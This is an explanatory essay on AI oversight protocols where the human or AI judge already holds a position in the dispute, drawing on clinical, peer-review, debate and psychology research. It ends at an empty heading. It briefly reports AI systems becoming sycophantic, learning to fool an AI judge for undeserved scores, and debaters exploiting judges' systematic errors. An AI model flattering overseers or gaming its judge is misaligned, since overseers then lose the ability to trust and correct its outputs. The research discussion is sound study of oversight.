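# Oversight protocols where the judge is also a party to the dispute

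## What it means to rule on a disagreement one is part of

AI oversight is the practice of checking what an AI system says or proposes before anyone acts on it or uses it to train the system further. The final decision usually belongs to an overseer, a person or another AI system with authority to accept or reject the output. For instance, the overseer may be a doctor who can follow or dismiss a warning on her screen, or an engineer who approves changes to a program. Overseers often already have a view of the case, and sometimes the AI contradicts it. The overseer is then a party to the disagreement, and if she rules on it, she is self-judging. Courts have an old maxim against judging one's own cause, but designers of AI oversight often choose self-judging deliberately, for mostly sensible reasons. That choice affects which mistakes go uncaught, including the overseer's own.

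### The protocol in steps

Self-judging oversight has a simple sequence:

1. The overseer forms a view of the case, her prior position.
2. The AI gives a different answer, or objects to hers.
3. The overseer hears the objection and whatever reasons come with it.
4. She rules, keeping her position or giving it up in whole or part.
5. The ruling stands as the decision, or it becomes a training signal: data from which developers adjust how the AI behaves later.

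Psychologists call an arrangement like the first four steps a judge-advisor system, and most experiments on the subject use one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, people decided, saw the advice and then decided again. The first decision has to be recorded, or nobody can tell whether the advice changed it.

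Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, follows the sequence closely. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool in Penda's medical records system built on a large language model. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the tool reviews the record and returns green, yellow or red. Red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge, but she can then keep or change her decision. Penda tracked the share of visits whose last alert in any category was still red. In the first month, that share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues for whom the tool ran silently, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Coaching later lowered the share. In a 2026 trial of the tool, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely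 or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the alerts, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Peer reviewers of scientific papers can also have to rule on a disagreement they are part of. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in which an AI system commented on reviewers' reviews and each reviewer chose whether to revise. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in a randomly chosen control group. Much of the feedback was advice to be more specific, which a reviewer can follow without conceding anything. The comments closest to a real dispute pointed to a passage in the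 paper that might already answer the reviewer's objection.

The third example is a rater, someone who compares two AI answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose the rater believes a false claim, and one answer endorses it while the other corrects it. Picking the endorsement is a ruling in the rater's own favour, and its effects go beyond the case. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers as raters would, to many such choices, and then train the AI towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what happens next. Let A be 1 when an answer endorses the false belief in a prompt and 0 when it does not, let r be the answer's score, and let β be the strength of the training. In their idealised model, training changes the rate of endorsement by

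Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before this training, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. For weak training this comes to roughly β · Cov(A, r), which is positive whenever endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. A modest lean among raters can therefore turn into a more frequent habit in the model, and affect users whom the raters never met. The effect nearly vanishes where the model already corrects the claim almost every time, because there are few endorsements for training to favour.

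In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters favor agreeable answers in three collections of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with a user's true factual claims. These results weaken the idea that raters simply reward flattery, but they leave room for problems with some kinds of claims. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another. Ordinary users can also act as raters. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an account of a faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025, lists a new reward signal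 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among several changes that may together have made the model sycophantic, that is, too ready to agree.

The sequence also assumes that the AI voices its disagreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give a reason it might not. In their mathematical model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in advertisements, and the user checks some answers against the truth. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best with an AI that exaggerates, pushing its answers away from what she expected. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, every optimal policy shifts at least some answers towards her existing belief, even though the company gains nothing from agreement itself. The result is theoretical and takes the user's checking habits as given,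 but it suggests that an overseer who mainly checks answers that contradict her may receive fewer such answers.

### Four ways of being a party

Much of the theory of oversight starts from a judge who has no stake in the dispute. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker judge to reliably check a more capable AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, in which two AI systems state answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal judge of a debate as someone who has neutral expectations and does not know which side the AI under test favours, but adds that real evaluators are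 unlikely to arrive without prior beliefs. A judge who comes to the case fresh may be ignorant or careless, but has no position to protect. An overseer can fall short of this neutrality in four ways.

The plainest way for a judge to be part of a disagreement is to already hold a belief about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence before hearing any AI argument, then ruled on it afterwards. These judges had not written the claims and had no duty to defend them, but their prior beliefs set them apart from a fresh judge, who would begin undecided. Irving and colleagues had earlier asked whether any argument in a debate could move a judge who already believes the false answer.

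A judge who has written a claim or publicly committed to it must take back earlier words to rule against it, unlike a fresh judge or one who only believed the claim. A reviewer may hesitate to withdraw a criticism even after they have privately stopped believing it. Penda faced this problem when it considered running its tool only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Korom and colleagues report that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to reverse. Penda moved the check earlier, before the clinician had committed to a plan in front of anyone.

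An assigned role can make someone a party to a dispute, whatever she believes. If an engineer's job is to argue for a product's release and she also rules on an AI's safety warning about it, her job commits her to one side, whereas a judge with no part in the dispute has a duty only to the right answer. Raters may have milder versions of such a role. In one of the collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves, while in another, real users voted on answers to their own questions. The preference for agreement was similar, at 10.6 and 8.6 points respectively, but the collections differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of playing a part.

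A personal stake is the money, reputation, or blame that an overseer stands to gain or lose by the outcome. The outcome doesn't affect a fresh judge. Cheng and Reshidi mention a common case in which the user is held responsible for an error only if the AI's advice led her away from the status quo. Even an open-minded user then has reason to check contradictions more carefully than confirmations. A stake can also push the overseer to defer to the AI. Penda told each clinician how often she left alerts red and how she ranked among her peers, which gave her slightly more reason not to ignore the tool.

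In working life, people who rule on a disagreement they are part of usually believe their position, have committed to it, and are accountable for it. A clinician, for example, believes her diagnosis, has written it down and perhaps announced it, and will answer for it. Experiments mostly test belief alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, whose prior position is often an answer they gave moments earlier to a question of no consequence to them. Such studies may understate how firmly professionals hold to their positions.

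### Three biases

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) describe how a clinician who suspects one disease orders tests that would support it, reads ambiguous findings as support, and examines contrary findings more severely or discounts them. They distinguish this from anchoring, in which an early piece of information, even an irrelevant number, pulls later estimates towards itself without changing how the person searches for evidence. To tell the two apart, one has to know what the clinician suspected beforehand, which they criticise an existing experiment for not recording.

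Motivated reasoning favors the conclusion a person wants, whatever they believed before. It can therefore conflict with confirmation bias, which favors what they already believe. A doctor who fears that her child has a serious illness may read an unclear scan as bad news through confirmation bias, or as good news through motivated reasoning, because she badly wants to be wrong. An overseer defending her own work rarely feels this conflict, because she both believes her answer and wants it to be right. When she rejects a sound objection, a researcher watching her often cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

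Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It normally works against the overseer's own position, but an overseer with no opinion can also accept a wrong answer because of it. It is harder to distinguish from confirmation bias when the overseer's strongest belief is about the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may assume a system is highly competent and so expect its answer to the current task to be right. An overseer who then discounts signs of error is both confirming a belief and deferring to a machine.

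### Two kinds of error

A retention error is keeping one's position when the challenger is right, and a concession error is giving up a position that was right. In one scheme from research on AI advice, which Raees and Papangelis review, these are called "incorrect self-reliance" and "incorrect AI reliance", respectively. The more common terms, under-reliance and over-reliance, are looser. Some studies count as over-reliance any case in which a person ends with the AI's wrong answer, even if the person started with that answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first decision already matches the advice.

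An overseer can err by refusing to concede when the AI is right or by conceding when it is wrong, and a worked example shows how these errors trade off. Take 1,000 cases with two possible answers each. The overseer's first view is right in 80% of them and the AI's answer in 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the remaining 260, where the AI is right in 180 and the overseer in 80. An overseer who never concedes therefore rules correctly in 800 cases (720 + 80), while one who always concedes rules correctly in 900 (720 + 180).

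| How often the overseer concedes | Retention errors | Concession errors | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 | 0 | 800 |
| Always | 0 | 80 | 900 |
| 75% of the time when the AI is right, 25% when she is right | 45 | 20 | 915 |
| 40% of the time when the AI is right, 10% when she is right | 108 | 8 | 864 |

The overseer in the last row can tell good objections from bad ones, since she concedes to good ones at four times the rate. She still does worse than someone who accepts everything the AI says, because she is wrong in 108 of the 180 cases where she holds firm. Her record would look good to an auditor who examined only her concessions, since 72 of the 80 were right.

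If she concedes a share c of the AI's correct objections and a share w of its mistaken ones, she makes 800 + 180c − 80w correct rulings. She does better than she would by accepting every objection only if 180c − 80w exceeds 100. Even an overseer who never gives up a correct view (w = 0) must therefore accept more than about 56% of the AI's correct objections to improve on the AI's judgment.

The figures depend on the AI being the more accurate of the two and on the two making their errors independently. If the accuracies were swapped, never conceding would yield 900 and always conceding 800. If both sides tended to fail on the same hard cases, so that both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, disagreements would fall to 180 and the AI would be right in 78% of them, up from 69%. The count also weights all mistakes equally, which a clinic cannot do because a missed tumour does more harm than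 an unnecessary blood test.

### Why the party is so often the judge

Protocols let a human who is party to a dispute rule on it partly to keep humans in charge. In all the approaches that Raees and Papangelis review, the human stays in control and is responsible for the final decision, and Penda built its tool on the same principle. This principle is a reason for a human to make the ruling, but a colleague who had not yet taken a side would satisfy it equally well.

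Expertise and responsibility are both reasons to let the human already involved judge the dispute. The clinician has examined the patient and the reviewer has read the paper, so each may know things missing from the record the AI works from. Many institutions also hold people accountable for the decisions they make, and it would be awkward to hold a clinician accountable for a treatment plan that someone else imposed over her objection.

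Parties to a dispute also end up judging it because time is short and there are few others to ask. Consultations in the Kenyan trial had a median length of 11 minutes, and Agweyu and colleagues note that primary care staff in such settings often decide without access to a senior colleague. At ICLR, the AI system sent three or four comments on each of nearly 19,000 reviews. Neutral readers would have had to rule on more than 55,000 comments within a review period of about four weeks.

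## When a prior view should count, and when it distorts the ruling

An overseer who has examined a patient or read a paper has some reason to trust her own view when an AI contradicts it. How much she should trust it depends on how often she and the AI are each right, and in simple cases probability theory gives an exact figure. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether an overseer who refuses to concede is showing sound judgement or bias, because she acts the same way in either case.

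### The odds after a disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers. Let h be the probability that the overseer's first view is right, and a the probability that the AI's answer is right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they make their errors independently, the chance that the overseer is right and the AI wrong is h(1 − a), and the chance of the reverse is a(1 − h). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the overseer is right, given that they disagree:

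(h / (1 − h)) × ((1 − a) / a)

With h = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the odds that she is right are 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31% (the 80 cases out of 260 in the earlier example). If she knows nothing else, she should expect to be the one who is wrong. But if she is 95% reliable on cases like this one, perhaps because they depend on a physical examination that the AI cannot perform, the odds become 19 × 1/9, about 2.1 to 1, and the probability that she is right rises to 68%. She can then keep her view without bias, though she will still be wrong in about a third of such disputes.

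Small changes in h, the overseer's accuracy, greatly affect how often she is right when she disagrees with the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she is right in 39% of disagreements when h is 0.85, 50% when it is 0.90 and 92% when it is 0.99. An overseer who judges her own dispute usually estimates h as well, so overrating herself even slightly can lead her to hold firm when she should concede.

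The formula holds only if both reliabilities describe this kind of case, because an AI that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on rare diseases. It applies when the overseer knows only that the AI disagrees, and she should then adjust her view according to how good the argument is. With three or more possible answers, as in most diagnoses, the ratio still compares the two sides correctly, but each is less likely to be right because both may be wrong.

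Independence is the condition most likely to fail. In the earlier example, shared errors made the overseer even less likely to be right in a disagreement. For an overseer with h = 0.95, they have the opposite effect. If both sides are wrong in 3% of cases, instead of the 0.5% that independence implies, her chance of being right in a disagreement rises from 68% to 78%. Shared errors thus make the more reliable side even more likely to be right when the two disagree. They also do harm that no ruling can repair, because two parties who make the same mistake do not disagree, and the overseer never has to reconsider.

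Errors may overlap heavily when the overseer is an AI. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how far AI judges' errors coincide when several vote on the same items, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always erring together). On one test set, panels of identical Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and panels of identical MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. The study tested judges voting together rather than an overseer checking another AI, but its results give some reason to doubt that a second model's agreement adds much.

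### How a prior view corrupts the evidence

A prior position can also properly affect how an overseer reads an objection. A teacher who knows that a student has mastered the material may reasonably read an unclear exam answer in the student's favour. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) argues that the mistake is to then treat the resulting grade as fresh evidence of the student's ability. An overseer likewise counts her prior position twice if she discounts an AI's objection because she trusts her diagnosis, and then feels surer of the diagnosis because the objection looked weak.

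Rabin and Schrag modelled this error mathematically. A person has to decide between two hypotheses and starts with no preference. She receives a series of signals, such as test results, each of which points to the truth with probability t, between 0.5 and 1. She updates her belief correctly after each one, except that once she leans towards a hypothesis, she misreads a signal against it as support with probability q. She never misreads a signal in its favour, and she does not know that she misreads any.

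Suppose that she currently leans towards the wrong hypothesis. For the next signal to move her towards the truth, it must point to the truth, which happens with probability t, and she must then read it correctly, which happens with probability 1 − q. The chance of both is t(1 − q). Otherwise she takes the signal as support for her error. All signals carry equal weight, so her belief depends only on how many she thinks she has seen on each side, and on average it drifts further from the truth when

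t(1 − q) < 1/2, that is, when q > 1 − 1/(2t).

For t = 0.7 the threshold is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29. Someone who misreads a quarter of the contrary signals still moves towards the truth with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and will eventually abandon her error. Someone who misreads 35% of them does so with probability 0.455, and further evidence tends to entrench her. She may still escape through a lucky run of signals. From Rabin and Schrag's formulas one can work out how often she does not, even if the evidence never stops coming:

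| Share of contrary signals misread (q), with t = 0.7 | Chance that the next signal moves her from error towards truth | Ends up certain of the wrong answer, having started undecided | Ends up certain of the wrong answer, having started 70% confident in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 52.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 45.5% | 9% | 24% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 19% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 17.5% | 27% | 84% |

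The last two columns differ only in the overseer's starting view. A fresh judge is in the second-to-last column, while an overseer with a wrong prior position is in the last. Weaker evidence lowers the threshold, so less bias is enough to trap her. The threshold is 0.44 when each signal is right 90% of the time, but only 0.09 when each is right 55% of the time.

The bias also changes how much trust an overseer's stated confidence deserves. With t = 0.7 and q = 0.5, two overseers who each believe they have seen three signals for A and two for B will both be 70% confident in A. Suppose one of them read the three signals for A first. She may have misread the second or third, but she read the signals for B correctly, because her bias only makes her misread signals against her current view. An observer who knew her bias and the order of the signals would put the probability of A at only 42%. The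 other overseer read the two signals for B first and came to favour A only after the last signal. Her bias worked against A for most of that time, so the same observer would put the probability of A at 81%. An overseer who has just conceded after long resistance may therefore have better grounds for her new view than she realises.

People have usually held their current view for most of the time they have been collecting evidence, so overconfidence is the more common result. Rabin and Schrag prove that a person with this bias is on average too confident in her favoured hypothesis, but is more often right than wrong about which hypothesis is true. The bias helps an overseer who starts out right. With t = 0.7 and q = 0.5, it halves the share of signals that wrongly count against her, from 30% to 15%. But when she is wrong, it also halves the share that rightly count against her, from 70% to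 35%. She makes fewer concession errors and more retention errors, and gets no better at telling good objections from bad ones.

More evidence therefore does not reliably correct the bias. Rabin and Schrag describe an employer who may sensibly decline to reward a biased agent for gathering information, even when gathering it costs almost nothing, because the better-informed agent would also be more overconfident and take larger risks. How far this applies to oversight depends on the size of q, which the model takes as given. The model also keeps q constant, although Rabin and Schrag expect people to misread more when they hold a view more strongly. Many rulings also depend on only one or two objections, which leaves little time for the judge's view to drift. The model fits a clinician's growing conviction over a week of tests better than it fits her response to a single alert.

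### Setting one's own reasoning aside

To use the odds formula, an overseer has to estimate how reliable she and the AI are without letting the dispute itself settle the estimate. Philosophers have argued at length about whether she must exclude the dispute in this way. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the principle that she must "Independence". Under this principle, when I assess someone else's opinion to decide whether to revise my own, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own.

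1. How far she should move towards the AI's answer depends on how likely it is that she, or the AI, has made a mistake.
2. The disagreement is itself a sign that her reasoning about this case may contain the mistake.
3. If she relies on that reasoning to assess the AI, she will conclude that the AI has erred, since its answer differs from hers. She would conclude the same however badly she had reasoned.
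4. A test that she passes however badly she has reasoned cannot show who made the mistake.
5. She should therefore judge the two sides on other grounds, such as their past accuracy, their training or whether one of them was working in poor conditions.

In Christensen's standard example, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. When they disagreed before, a calculator showed each of them right equally often, and neither is tired or drunk now. The first friend would be arguing in a circle if she concluded that her companion had made a mistake because the answer is $43. Even philosophers who reject Independence in general typically agree that she should become much less confident and should hardly favour her own figure over her friend's.

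Without some such principle, an overseer could conclude that she was the better judge without any independent evidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two people who think themselves equally good at judging horse races. They compare their verdicts on a long series of races but never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, she could add up the disagreements and become almost certain that she was the better judge. That would be absurd, because she has checked her verdicts only against themselves. Organisations run the same risk if they score an AI by its overseers' rulings. In the 1,000-case example, an overseer who never concedes would record the AI as wrong in every disagreement, and so as 74% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

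Under Elga's own rule, when you learn of a disagreement, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of this kind. That probability is 50% with a peer, lower with someone better than you, and higher with someone worse, as in the odds formula. It also depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. If your friend thinks badly in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. If she says that your share of a modest dinner is $280, you may favour yours strongly, because people whose answers strike you as absurd are usually the ones who have made a mistake. An overseer may likewise count her own certainty in her favour, but only to the extent that she has been right in earlier disagreements when she felt equally certain.

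A judge who sets aside the reasoning in dispute can still be prejudiced by their views on related questions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think Beth is unlikely to be right, because she thinks Beth has been wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Elga welcomes this result because it means people need not give up every controversial view. It is less welcome in oversight, because someone who doubts mainstream medicine on many points could rate an AI unreliable for agreeing with mainstream medicine, and then dismiss its objection on the next point without technically relying on the reasoning in dispute.

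In 2010 the philosopher Kelly objected that the principle gives the original evidence too little weight. Christensen illustrates the objection with two people who consider the same evidence and regard each other as equals. The evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One person, Right, arrives at 0.2, and the other, Wrong, at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both must revise their views equally to be rational, when only one had responded well to the evidence. In a companion case, the evidence again supports 0.2, but the two people arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They compromise at 0.8, and it would be strange if their agreement alone made that belief reasonable.

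Christensen accepts both observations but denies that Independence conflicts with them. The principle covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact of the disagreement, and cannot be expected to undo every earlier mistake. Wrong has a further reason to revise, which is the evidence he misread, and he is still at fault if he stops at 0.5. Right has made no mistake. Another person's error has misled her, and responding to misleading evidence is not irrational.

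His reply implies that a fresh judge can sometimes rely more firmly on the evidence than a party can, even if everyone involved is free of bias. Suppose a third person, about as capable as Right and Wrong, studies the same evidence and then learns what they concluded. She should end up below 0.5, because she reads the evidence as supporting 0.2 and finds one person who agrees and one who does not. Right cannot treat her own conclusion as a second opinion in the same way. Christensen compares her to someone who may have taken a drug that impairs algebra without the user noticing. That person has a reason to doubt his own algebra that an onlooker working through the same problem lacks.

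A clinician, for example, examines a feverish child and finds a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis, but does not enter it in the record. The AI reads only the record and suggests a viral infection. Independence allows her to take the stiff neck into account. That she examined the child and the AI did not is a circumstance of the disagreement, and she can cite it without assuming that her diagnosis is correct. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that a better-placed party should keep her belief. Elga would add that she should still learn from the AI. In his example, a forecaster thinks rain is unlikely but does not know that you have been seeding the clouds, and you should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew. The clinician can apply this by entering the stiff neck in the record and seeing whether the AI's advice changes.

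If the AI still disagrees, the two sides have nearly the same evidence and the philosophical dispute begins to matter. On Kelly's view, a clinician who has correctly seen that her patient's stiff neck points to meningitis has good reason to stand by her diagnosis. That may well be right, but a colleague who had mistaken an ordinary sore neck for something worse would feel equally justified, and neither can tell by introspection which of them she is. Independence is the better guide for a party who has to rule, because she can follow it without first knowing who is right. Kelly's point is a good reason to have someone else examine the neck. If the clinician already suspected meningitis when she noticed the stiffness, she may have misread it, as Rabin and Schrag's biased observer misreads signals, and it then supports her diagnosis less than it seems to.

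At 31% confidence, she should think the AI is more likely to be right but still refer the child to hospital, because missing meningitis is far worse than making an unnecessary referral. An auditor who saw only that she had overruled the AI could easily mistake this caution for stubbornness.

### What debate requires of its judge

The judge of a debate only has to follow the points on which the two AI systems differ. Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and illustrated it with an AI that reports how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit, too many for a human to count. The AI must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. Its opponent points to the false half, the AI divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a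 single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

For its formal result, "AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By checking a single AI's answer, this judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two ideal debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with memory limited in the same way, however long they take. The theorem depends on the judge getting the final, simple step right. If that step is to decide whether a number is prime, and a human judge wrongly believes on other grounds that it is, the liar wins even if the thousands of steps before it were correct.

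Irving and colleagues worried that a judge's ruling could be distorted by belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion instead of by its logic. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the honest side's line may rest on a premise that both AI systems accept and the judge does not. They inferred from the formal result that if judges are good enough, the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, limit what debate can do in practice. They did not know whether people are good enough. If people are not, they suggested, it might help to train judges, give more weight to the better ones, take a majority vote, or work out which questions people cannot judge reliably. They also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

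A judge who sometimes errs at random will usually give the right answer if asked repeatedly, but a judge whose prior position causes a systematic error will give the same wrong answer each time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a research note from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that a protocol can overcome systematic errors only by finding different questions to ask. A majority vote helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If independent judges are each right with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If a common misconception lowers that probability to 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

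*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines what happens when debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), such errors could let a dishonest debater win. A diverse jury may reduce the risk because its members are less likely to share the same false belief, but voting does not remove a bias that most of them share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that a jury must withstand the worst claims debaters could steer it towards, which is a stricter standard than good average accuracy. Tests of juries so far have measured the average. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) treats biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside others such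 as limited attention and expertise.

Training gives an AI system an incentive to find such errors, even if nobody intends this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that AI systems trained against an AI judge learn to fool it into giving undeserved high scores, and that adding an opposing debater reduces this. The opponent can expose a false claim, but doing so is harder if the judge will not accept the premise that shows the claim is false.

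UK AISI proposes a debate that would remain safe despite some systematic error. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of some set of questions, though which ones are unknown. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any he likes, on any questions he chooses, up to that share. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever of the questions those errors affect. Bob can easily defeat an argument that depends on a single human judgement, but one that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes may survive.

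It is hard to choose the set of questions on which to measure human error. People might be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, yet debaters could steer towards the other 1% until most of the judgements that decide debates were wrong. One can instead use the questions that trained debaters raise, which can be observed, but the error rate on those is still an assumption. A commenter on the note asked how anyone could measure it when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on the questions to get more accurate answers. Another was to raise ε, the allowance for human error, until the debates stop making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This bases ε on how much error the debates can tolerate, without establishing how often people are wrong.

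## Laboratory experiments on people judging their own side

An overseer's rulings alone rarely show whether she is biased, but researchers in a laboratory can give two groups the same evidence and vary only which side they are on. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have done this with studies of the death penalty, logic puzzles and a motorcycle accident. No AI contradicted the participants, but they too had to weigh a case against their own side.

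### Two sides reading the same studies

The best-known experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), tested 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. They saw each study's result first, then its methods, its critics' objections and the researchers' replies. The experimenters varied which research method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. The students rated each study on scales from −8 to 8.

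Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The average ratings of how convincing each study was were:

| | Supporters, study finding deterrence | Supporters, study finding none | Opponents, study finding deterrence | Opponents, study finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (48 students) | 1.4 | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
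| Replication (118 people) | 4.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

In both experiments, each side preferred the study that agreed with it, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Each side also rated the research in that study as better done.

Lord and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But when they had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result. They reported moving towards their own side only after reading the methods and criticisms, whichever study they had read. Perhaps they needed to find faults in a contrary study before they could dismiss it.

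This stronger conclusion has not held up well. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, and Guess and Coppock report that no replication measuring attitudes before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people rated evidence that supported their views much more highly, but the polarization they observed was in self-reported change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

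Guess and Coppock's main objection is that the original experiment had no control group. Every student read both studies, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of either one. In a larger experiment with nearly 700 people, they randomly varied how many reports each person read for and against deterrence, from none to two. Each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among people with the most extreme initial attitudes, and by about 0.2 points among the rest. People can therefore call an objection weak and still move somewhat towards it. An overseer who does this may make many retention errors, but further objections should not normally make her more stubborn.

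### People's own arguments in someone else's name

An overseer has often argued for her position as well as believing it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people judge their own arguments when they don't recognise them. Participants solved five logic puzzles, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw every puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and what looked like another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer. On one puzzle, the experimenters told the participant she had given an answer she had not given, and presented her real answer and argument as someone else's.

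About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. The others rejected their own argument 56% of the time in the first experiment, which had 237 participants, and 58% of the time in the second, which had 174. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, 66% versus 41% of the time in the first experiment and 69% versus 43% in the second.

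People did not discriminate in this way when they knew the arguments were their own. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer to each puzzle, then had to justify it and could revise it. On the puzzle that the experimenters later switched, 141 participants kept their quick answer and 23 changed it. Wrong answers were not significantly more likely to change than right ones, so having to write out their reasons hardly helped participants find their mistakes.

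The participants who missed the switch were in effect overseers defending a position someone had given them. In the first experiment, those defending a wrong answer made a retention error 41% of the time, and those defending a right answer made a concession error 34% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an overseer with these error rates would make about 879 correct rulings, compared with 800 if they never conceded and 900 if they always did.

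The experiment's main weakness is that its main analysis excluded everyone who noticed the switch, and people who had solved the puzzle correctly were more likely to notice. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the puzzles or their own answers. Inattention could explain why they rejected so many of their own arguments, but not why they rejected bad ones more often than good ones.

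Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a related test in which people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. This suggests that distrust of a stranger did not make the participants stricter. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion, and only superficially when they agree. If so, an overseer may read an AI's objection quite carefully, and the greater danger is that she hardly checks the reasoning behind her own view.

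### Sides assigned by chance

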